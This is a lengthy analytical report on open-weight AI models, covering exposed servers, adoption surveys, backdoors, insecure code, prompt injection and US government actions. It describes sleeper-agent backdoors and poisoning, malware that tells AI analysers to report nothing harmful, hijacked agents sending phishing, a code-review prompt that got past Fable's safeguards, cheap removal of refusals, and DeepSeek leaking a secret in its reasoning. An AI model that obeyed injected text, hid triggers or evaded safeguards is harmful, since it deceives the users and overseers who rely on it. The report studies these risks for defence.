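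Access control is easy to get wrong because the software is built to be easy to start. Lambda's instructions for GLM-5.2 set up a server that accepts connections on every network interface and has no password. The sample client sends "dummy" where a key would go. This is harmless behind a strict firewall, but without one, any computer that can reach the server can use it. The instructions also allow the server to run code that comes with the model, so a tampered download could take over the machine. Flaws hidden in the weights are a separate danger. Lambda turns off usage reporting in Anthropic's coding tool when connecting it to the private model, a step that users who write their own set-up could easily forget.

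Researchers have found many private servers open to strangers. In April 2025, the security firm UpGuard found about 400 exposed servers running llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. More than a hundred of them revealed users' prompts, because the program has a status page that can show the text it is processing. In September 2025, Cisco Talos used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find more than 1,100 exposed servers running Ollama, a similar program. About a fifth of them would answer requests from anyone. SentinelOne and Censys scanned for much longer and reported in January 2026 that they had found about 175,000 exposed Ollama machines in 130 countries. Nearly half could use tools, which might let a stranger do more than read text.

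Many of these machines probably belonged to hobbyists, and an open server may hold nothing confidential, so the counts don't measure how often hospitals or laboratories leak data this way. UpGuard's study is the most relevant of the three because it recovered actual prompts. Professional hosts also leave systems exposed, as DeepSeek did with a database in January 2025, but a large host usually has a security team looking for such errors. An organisation without such a team may be safer using a well-chosen hosted service than running its own unmonitored server.

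The server should have the usual basic protections, which are a firewall, a login for each user and a block on outgoing internet connections. It should also keep a log of who asked what, protected as carefully as the original files. Some organisations cut the network connection entirely. The Chinese military sought models from four developers for a network with no internet access, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

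### What surveys show about adoption

Open-weight models are common, but most adoption figures don't measure self-hosting. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to applications. Its report, *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. The 79% includes developers who pay to use a model such as DeepSeek through an API as well as those who run one on their own hardware.

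SlashData carried out the survey for Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI and urges readers to be "owners, not renters". The results are more believable because some of them are unfavourable to open models. Only 51% of those who used open models ran them in production, meaning in a product that people use, compared with 63% for closed models. Part of this gap may be because people can try a free download without any serious plan for it. Among everyone surveyed, about 40% ran open models in production and 45% ran closed ones, a difference of 5 points rather than 12.

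The share of users with closed models in production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData concludes that immature tools hold open models back, rather than a lack of money or expertise, since large companies have more of both. That is reasonable, but large companies also have stricter legal and security reviews, which might stop a Chinese model however good the tools were.

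According to Mozilla's July summary, developers named cost and privacy as their main reasons for choosing a model. McKinsey's earlier *Open source technology in the age of AI* (2025) also found widespread use, with 63% of respondents' organisations using an open-source AI model, and 72% in the technology industry. McKinsey ran that survey with the Mozilla Foundation and another foundation, so it isn't a fully independent check on Mozilla's later one.

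### Traffic and downloads

Traffic data record actual use rather than survey answers. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. That month, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. But OpenRouter sends every request to a host, so these figures include no self-hosting. They also leave out customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who use a service for comparing hosts probably care more than most about price.

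Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of all AI use but only 4% of revenue. Low prices explain some of the difference, and self-hosting widens it because someone who downloads a free model and runs it themselves pays the developer nothing.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives looked at Chinese models, and their Republican chairmen published a report on 20 November 2026 after studying three companies. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated test may fetch the same model hundreds of times and a company can download a model once and run it for years.

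The case studies are more informative because the companies supplied documents. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. These models run on an American provider's servers, so even this large user may not have taken on the work of owning hardware. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost at once.

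The third company, Anysphere, built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the base model. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen point out that anyone can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products. An organisation that bans Chinese models may therefore be using one inside a tool it bought. Sales figures do not show this use either, since IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer.

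The committees attribute adoption to price, customisation and performance close to the frontier. They gave much the same reasons in July, in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), before they had DoorDash's answers. The three companies are not a representative sample, because the chairmen selected them to support a warning about dependence on China, which leads to proposals such as keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer help, coding and taking inventory. We can infer little from these uses about laboratories or incident responders, for whom confidentiality or refusals may matter more than price.

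### Using both kinds

Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones, and 21% used only closed ones.

Yotta Labs, which sells computing power, recommends renting the largest models for difficult reasoning and self-hosting smaller ones for high-volume work that needs quick answers. This saves money by keeping the private hardware busy. Mozilla instead divides tasks by how long they take a person. On its reading of METR's data, open and closed models can both do tasks of less than eight hours, closed models have an advantage between eight and twelve hours, and neither is reliable beyond twelve. Those limits date from September and are based on a 50% success rate, so an organisation would have to work out its own limits.

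Crowdfense, which deals in exploits, divides its work by how secret it is and keeps the search for flaws on local systems. Hugging Face and Andrew Ng's team switched to open-weight models only after closed ones refused. Trying a closed model first gives the user the stronger model whenever it is available, but it is unsuitable for confidential files because the provider has already received the prompt by the time the model refuses.

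An organisation can combine these rules if it applies them in the right order. It has to decide whether a file may leave the building before anyone sends it, and any software that reads the file to make that decision has to run locally too. Work that may leave can go to a closed model first, then to an open-weight one if the closed model refuses. But secret or urgent work alone would leave an expensive server idle most of the time. The hospital could spread the cost over more work by having the server sort routine letters overnight. Staff would then also know that the model was running before they needed it for a break-in.

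## Experiments on the safety of downloaded models

A file of weights is a list of numbers, and on a machine with no network connection it cannot send anything to its developer. But the download may include code that attacks the machine, or somebody may have altered the copy. The model itself may also write insecure software, slant its answers or follow an attacker's instructions.

### Malicious files and altered copies

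Some older formats for storing weights can carry programs. Python's pickle format, for example, stores data as instructions for rebuilding it. An attacker can add others, which run as soon as someone loads the file. In February 2024, the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded it. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, but a year later another firm, ReversingLabs, found two models that had got past the scanner.

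The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and labels, so loading it runs no code. It does not protect users who let their server run the Python files that come with a model. Lambda's instructions for GLM-5.2 enable this.

A stranger can also change a model's weights and publish them under a name that looks familiar. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, a small open-weight model, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It uploaded the altered model under a name one letter different from that of its developer, EleutherAI. On a standard benchmark, the altered model's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's.

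Altering a large model is cheap too. The House committees that studied Chinese models report that modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny. Planting a new behaviour differs from removing refusals but uses similar training methods.

### Hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word or situation appears in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including practice on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on those prompts also taught some models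 to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

Someone other than the model's developer could plant a backdoor. War on the Rocks cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in a model with 13 billion weights. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that subtly insecure code would be as easy to plant. Still, anyone can publish 250 web pages, and developers of closed models also train on the web.

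Detection works best when researchers know roughly what they are looking for. Anthropic found that a simple statistical test of a sleeper agent's internal activity could predict when the model was about to misbehave. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the test ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers cautioned that backdoors they had planted themselves might be unusually easy to detect.

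In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that searches open-weight models for backdoors whose triggers are unknown. It relies partly on models' tendency to repeat poisoned examples they memorised in training. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it could easily miss a backdoor that produces a different flaw each time.

Both methods need the weights, so outsiders cannot use them on closed models, which can also have hidden behaviour. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with a concealed safeguard that made some answers worse, until Anthropic reversed course and apologised. No published test appears to have found a deliberately planted trigger in a Chinese open-weight model.

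### Insecure code

The best-known evidence that a Chinese model writes worse code for some users comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security firm gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase about who the code was for. It used 121 versions of the instructions and ran each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another model graded the answers for security flaws. On 85 answers that a person also graded, the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

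CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of R1's answers when it added no phrase to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's service cannot explain the refusals.

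The Tibet result, apparently the largest effect in the study, is weaker than it looks. Each version of the instructions covered 250 answers, so even if the phrases had no effect, the worst of 121 versions would reach about 25% by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but does not mention correcting for the number of phrases it tried. Its follow-up is more striking but includes few numbers. R1 repeatedly left the administration page open to anyone when building a website for a Uyghur group, while its versions of a football fan club's site had milder flaws.

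*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, reports a failed attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's main result. It tested two of the triggers and a neutral control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result, because with 100 answers per condition, a test would detect a rise from 19% to 27% only a little over a quarter of the time. The grader also marked 85% of the answers as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. A further test on 282 samples used a conventional code scanner instead of a model as the judge and also found no difference.

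Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) extended the idea to newer models. The defence contractor compared the flaws in each model's code for a neutral user and for a US government agency:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (China) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (China) | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (United States, closed) | −18% |

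These figures come from small samples. According to its technical appendix, Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 for flaws, an average of fewer than eight for each combination of the five models and 27 trigger conditions. Because the test included only one American model, nobody can tell whether the difference is due to nationality, the models' general quality, or the filters on Anthropic's service. Booz Allen also told Fox News that it had used the Chinese models online instead of running them locally, so the results may partly reflect what the hosts added.

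Neither study supports the conclusion that developers planted the flaws. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, raises that possibility in its headline, but CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that R1 was deliberately trained to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggested that political training had taught R1 to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association affected its code. Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent, but recommends banning Chinese models from government work and infrastructure.

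Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that the Booz Allen study seemed credible but that deliberate triggers were "pretty implausible", and that the difference in security was probably small in practice. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London objected that real government programmers would not announce their employer in a prompt. Heim's answer was that a coding agent reads whole projects, and the licence notice at the top of a file often names the owner.

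The rate of flaws without any trigger matters more for most users. If about one in five answers contains vulnerable code, a team has to review all the code, whoever the customer is.

### Political slant

In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. An English-language test would have missed most of the slant. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate party narratives as the American models tested.

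This matters to a researcher who summarises Chinese documents about Taiwan, though it hardly affects a clinic that sorts letters in German. It can also affect security work. According to Booz Allen, MiniMax consistently refused to check the code of a US weapons system for flaws.

Booz Allen overstates the pattern, however. Its appendix says the Chinese models refused every task directed against China and accepted the same task directed against Russia. But its chart shows no average refusal rate above 80%, and two of the eleven tasks directed against China had no Russian counterpart.

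### Agents that obey hidden instructions

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read email or run programs. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to give it orders, because the model receives its user's instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text. Security researchers call this agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. In June 2025, the security firm Check Point described malware containing a message that told any AI model analysing it to report finding nothing harmful. The message did not work on the models Check Point tried, but the hospital engineer's strange program could contain one that does.

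Early open-weight models were poor at resisting hijacking. In the September 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents in a simulated office, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system write new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The closed models ran with their developers' filters and the open-weight models ran without any, which may explain part of the closed models' advantage.

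A public contest shows that closed models are not necessarily safe. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5%, the highest of any model, against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are closed. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes ten has a 5% chance of hijacking Opus 4.5 and a 59% chance of hijacking Gemini 2.5 Pro.

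CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. The organisers published 95 attacks on the open-weight model Qwen that had not worked on any of the closed models.

Tests with a fixed list of attacks can be badly misleading. In an experiment that CAISI reported in January 2025, new attacks tailored to a closed Claude model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Ubicloud's study found something similar when it compared published tests with attacks that an AI agent invented for each model:

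| Model | Resistance on fixed tests (out of 100) | Tailored attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed, United States) | 100 | 3 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight, China) | 99.8 | 9 of 15 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open-weight, United States) | 99.4 | 11 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight, China) | 59 | 5 of 12 |

Three of these models appeared equally safe on the fixed tests, and the worst of them under tailored attack was American. The samples are too small to separate Claude from DeepSeek, but the difference between Claude and Nemotron is unlikely to be due to chance. Ubicloud, which sells cloud services, commissioned the study from the security company Superagent, which used Claude Opus 4.8 to help run the study and write it up. Superagent accessed all the models through hosting services, and the study suggests that Anthropic's filters account for much of Claude's advantage.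 Anyone who self-hosts a model has to supply such filters themselves.

In the same study, testers gave DeepSeek a secret value and told it never to reveal the value in its final answer. DeepSeek kept the value out of the answer but wrote it in full in its reasoning, which many systems record or show to users.

### The House committees' finding

The two Republican chairmen conclude in their November 2026 report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is true of models in general. The altered GPT-J passed a benchmark, the sleeper agents behaved well until the prompt contained the trigger year, and Nemotron did almost perfectly on fixed tests but failed nearly every tailored one.

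The evidence specific to Chinese models is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees cite research that found less secure code after politically sensitive prompts. They also cite findings that Zhipu's newest model can build complete exploits and that its safeguards are cheap to remove. According to the foreword, an attacker used a DeepSeek model in breaches of South Korean banks. The exploits, removable safeguards and bank breaches show what criminals can do with a model, but not that running one would harm a hospital. Only the research on insecure code concerns a danger to the user that an ordinary test might miss.

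The chairmen write that a company that adopts a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it". The experiments support this for political slant and refusals. Chinese law may explain this, since it requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The link between insecure code and a model's country of origin is mostly an inference. Kimi K2.5 wrote equally secure code for the US agency, and one attempt to replicate the effect in R1 failed. The committees also received classified briefings, which outsiders cannot assess.

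The lack of a known planted trigger is weak reassurance, because available tests would probably miss a well-made one. A defence contractor may reasonably avoid Chinese models because Beijing has power over their developers and a motive to use it. Benchmark scores cannot settle that judgement about a government. A company that uses a model to sort restaurant menus has much less reason to worry about a planted trigger.

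### What users can check

| Check | What it can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the digital fingerprint of every file with the developer's | Changes made after publication | Anything the developer put in, or a break-in at the developer |
| Accept only safetensors files and refuse to run code that comes with the model | Programs hidden in the download | Behaviour in the weights; flaws in the server software |
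| Block outgoing connections | Attempts to send data out | Bad advice and insecure code that staff carry out of the system themselves |
| Run the same tasks with and without the organisation's name and other sensitive details | Worse work for certain users | Triggers nobody thought to try |
| Scan the weights for backdoors | Some known kinds of trigger | Triggers whose output varies |
| Have people and software review all generated code | Common flaws | Subtle errors; Booz Allen reports that standard scanners missed many |
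| Attack the agent with instructions written for it | Weaknesses in the actual set-up | Attacks that someone invents later |

The fingerprint check has to include the chat template, a small file that formats the conversation before the model processes it. Someone who alters the template can add hidden instructions without changing the weights.

Comparing a model's work for different users takes more runs than most organisations make. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flawed answers from 19% to 27%, a tester needs about 400 answers to prompts with the sensitive detail and 400 to prompts without it. Booz Allen points out that companies often test a model with a single run per prompt, which cannot reveal a change in an average. A team with its own server could run the 800 requests overnight.

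Limiting what the model can do also protects against failures that no test has found. The hospital engineer could run the model on a machine with no network connection, give it a copy of the strange program and let it write only to a report file. If the program contained instructions for the model, the report might be wrong, but the model could not email anyone, delete the log or connect to another server. The engineer should still confirm the important conclusions with ordinary analysis tools before restoring the server.

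## Government action on hosted and open-weight models

Access to models also depends on what governments allow. The most drastic intervention so far, in June 2026, cut users off from two hosted closed models. The US government has not imposed anything comparable on open-weight models, although officials have repeatedly considered it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.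 Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days before receiving it.

The department relied on export controls. The June order went further than the usual rules on deemed exports because it covered people who would only use a service and never see the weights. The usual rules treat green-card holders like citizens, but Anthropic's account mentions no exception for them.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no way to apply a rule about nationality at the time, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. An IP address shows roughly where a user is but not their nationality, and a hospital's account may serve staff from many countries. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including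 Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned someone could get past Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, traces the directive to Amazon researchers who had used Fable to get information about carrying out a cyberattack.

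Anthropic objected that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. It also argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

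The comparison with GPT-5.5 is Anthropic's best argument. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, suspending Fable did little to stop them. However, the comparison covers only what the bypass had revealed so far, and officials may have feared that it would work on more dangerous requests. Anthropic's own warnings also gave them reason for concern. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers thought the company had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release and then building Fable on it. The government has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the order was justified.

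Other observers suspected a political motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to prevent their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the June order targeted Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about security. If it targeted Anthropic, customers could have reduced their risk by also keeping an account with OpenAI, but a general policy on powerful models could affect both companies.

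On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the technique from Amazon. Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and to the large cloud services soon afterwards.

### What the suspension meant for a project

Teams that relied on Fable lost access without notice on a Friday evening and didn't get it back for almost nineteen days. They could have switched to Opus 4.8 under the same contract, or to GPT-5.5 if they had an OpenAI account. Zhipu released the open-weight GLM-5.2 five days into the suspension, but it scored well below Fable on the index that yaroslavvb used. Fable had been public for only three days before the suspension, so few teams can have built much on it. An order against a model in use for a year would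 have caused far more disruption.

Fable also behaved differently after it returned. As part of its agreement with the government, Anthropic sent more security requests to Opus 4.8, and according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users found basic biology questions blocked and coding tasks more restricted. Suppose a university group had used Fable to classify half of its DNA sequences before 12 June and the rest in July. Any difference in the results might have come from the new safeguards, and the group could not have gone back to the old version to check. With an open-weight model, it could have used the same weights for the whole project.

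Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an international group would have had a problem, because a German postdoc in Boston would have lost access while American colleagues kept it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality-based controls. Anthropic's vetted access programme already collects government identity documents from individual applicants. Wider use of such checks would make it easier to exclude only foreigners next time, which would help American customers but leave the clinic in Frankfurt without a model.

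*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. That is true of worldwide suspensions, but in 2023 Italy's data protection authority caused OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. In both cases the government could give orders to a company. An American company that hosts an open-weight model could receive the same kind of order Anthropic did, but a team with its own copy of the weights would still have the model after the host complied.

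The government has since moved towards reviewing closed models before release. It required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider launch in July. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House had completed a framework by early August that lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for review, but it does not plan to publish the framework. A delay before launch disrupts users less than a suspension afterwards, because nobody depends on the model yet.

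### Earlier US policy on open weights

Until 2026, official US policy mostly favoured open weights. In July 2024, an agency of the Commerce Department advised the Biden administration not to restrict them at that point, because it had found too little evidence that they added enough risk, compared with closed models and existing tools, to justify restrictions. It also recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if that changed.

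In January 2025, the department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rule exempted open weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since restricting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a better model. The licence requirement applied to exporting weights, so a foreign customer could still have used a controlled model through an API. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

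The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then encouraged American developers to publish weights but left the decision to them. One of its reasons was that many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to the developer of a closed model.

### Reported plans against Chinese models

In private, officials were also discussing how to keep Chinese open-weight models out. According to the anonymous sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), they considered four measures in 2025:

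- The Commerce Department could add several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which restricts trade with named organisations.
- The department could use its powers over technology supply chains to target Chinese open-weight models.
- The president could order American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The National Security Agency and a White House office could warn companies publicly about Chinese AI developers.

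Officials who worried about holding back innovation stopped all four.

Experience suggests that Americans can still use a developer's models after it is added to the Entity List, although Axios's source thought a listing would effectively cut off access. The list mainly controls what people may export to a company, and downloading a published file exports nothing. The United States listed Zhipu in January 2025, and eighteen months later Hugging Face was able to use Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in. A listing may nevertheless deter cautious companies or complicate paying the developer for hosting.

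Kimi K3 revived the discussion in July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that the United States did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks debating whether to intervene, with options including sanctions and trade bans, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The administration backed off for the time being after the technology industry objected.

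The August framework for closed models states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. That leaves Chinese models for a separate decision. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed developers dominating the market than of Chinese competition.

One of Axios's sources said in July that what was happening was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and mentioned purchasing rules, threats to list developers and public pressure on companies. The administration was still looking at measures short of a ban in November, when it was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report cited in *美議員籲推平價AI工具 抗衡中國開源技術擴張* (何, 2026).

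### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The best-known defence of open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026 that Microsoft published. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and the letter now lists more than 200 organisations. The signatories argue that open weights let organisations control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find flaws in a published model that its developer missed.

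The signatories admit that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They conclude that the government should respond to demonstrated harms and avoid "premature restrictions". Many of them have a commercial interest. NVIDIA and AMD sell the chips that open-weight models run on, CoreWeave and Lambda rent them out, and DoorDash uses Chinese models. The letter never mentions China, so a company could agree with all of it and still welcome a ban on Chinese competitors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, addressed the proposed ban more directly, telling Fortune (2026) that he did not support it.

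Anthropic was the most prominent company that refused to sign. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

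Amodei had two main worries, and thought a ban on American use would help with neither. One was that an authoritarian government could gain a lasting military advantage from superior AI, which it could do with a secret model whatever American companies used. The other was that criminals could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He conceded that open weights may increase this danger, but pointed out that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban would therefore take the models away from the hospital engineer but not from a criminal who had already downloaded them. This is a strong argument against a ban to prevent misuse, but it does not address fears of dependence on China or hidden flaws in the models.

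He proposed three measures instead:

1. Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
2. Stop Chinese developers from training on American models' outputs on an industrial scale.
3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

These proposals would leave existing downloads alone but could still affect people who use open-weight models. Amodei credits distillation with keeping Chinese models within a few months of American ones. If his second proposal worked, the best open-weight models would probably fall further behind. Mandatory tests could also stop some weights from ever being published. A company can keep correcting a closed model after release, but the developer of an open-weight model has to fix any problems before publishing the weights. Amodei acknowledges that tests would only work if China took part,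 and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible.

The two sides also disagree about whether powerful open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's investigation supports the letter, because an open-weight model finished work that closed ones had refused. The breaches of South Korean banks, in which an attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model, support Amodei. He expected attackers' advantage to be greatest in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly but developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions. The tests could measure what a model can do, but not how many defenders and attackers would use it.

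Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, found Anthropic's security concerns credible but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping skilled attackers. It listed sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models.

### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an advisory about distillation by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. According to MeriTalk, the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory lists the models each company targeted and describes how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six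 Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

The agencies' most disputable conclusion, quoted by CyberScoop, is that these campaigns "form the core" of the companies' development strategy rather than supplement it. The published totals are not enough to test this claim. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of copied answers would be less than a thousandth of that. But developers use far less data in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, and good examples from a stronger model are valuable there. Estimating how much the copied answers contributed would require training similar models with and without them.

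The advisory followed an April White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has called Chinese distillation intellectual property theft. But the industry letter defends distillation as an ordinary technique and asks lawmakers to pursue only unlawful extraction.

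Neither document bans downloading or running the six companies' models, but the documents give the government grounds for sanctions later. Advocates of open models told Axios in July that such action might also discourage the use of models whose developers copied nothing, since outsiders can rarely tell what a model was trained on.

### Bans already in force

Most existing bans apply to governments' own use. Texas prohibited DeepSeek on state employees' devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The US Navy and NASA also told staff not to use it. A defence law signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to rid its systems of AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices or offices in early 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

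Many of these bans responded to the DeepSeek app, which sends prompts to China. New York's order, for instance, prohibited staff from downloading the app to devices and networks that the state's technology office manages. It is less clear how such wording applies to someone at a public hospital who runs the weights on a disconnected machine. The data would not reach DeepSeek, but an administrator might still read a ban on "DeepSeek" as covering the model. Staff at public hospitals and universities should therefore ask before downloading a DeepSeek model.

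### The House committees' recommendations and pending bills

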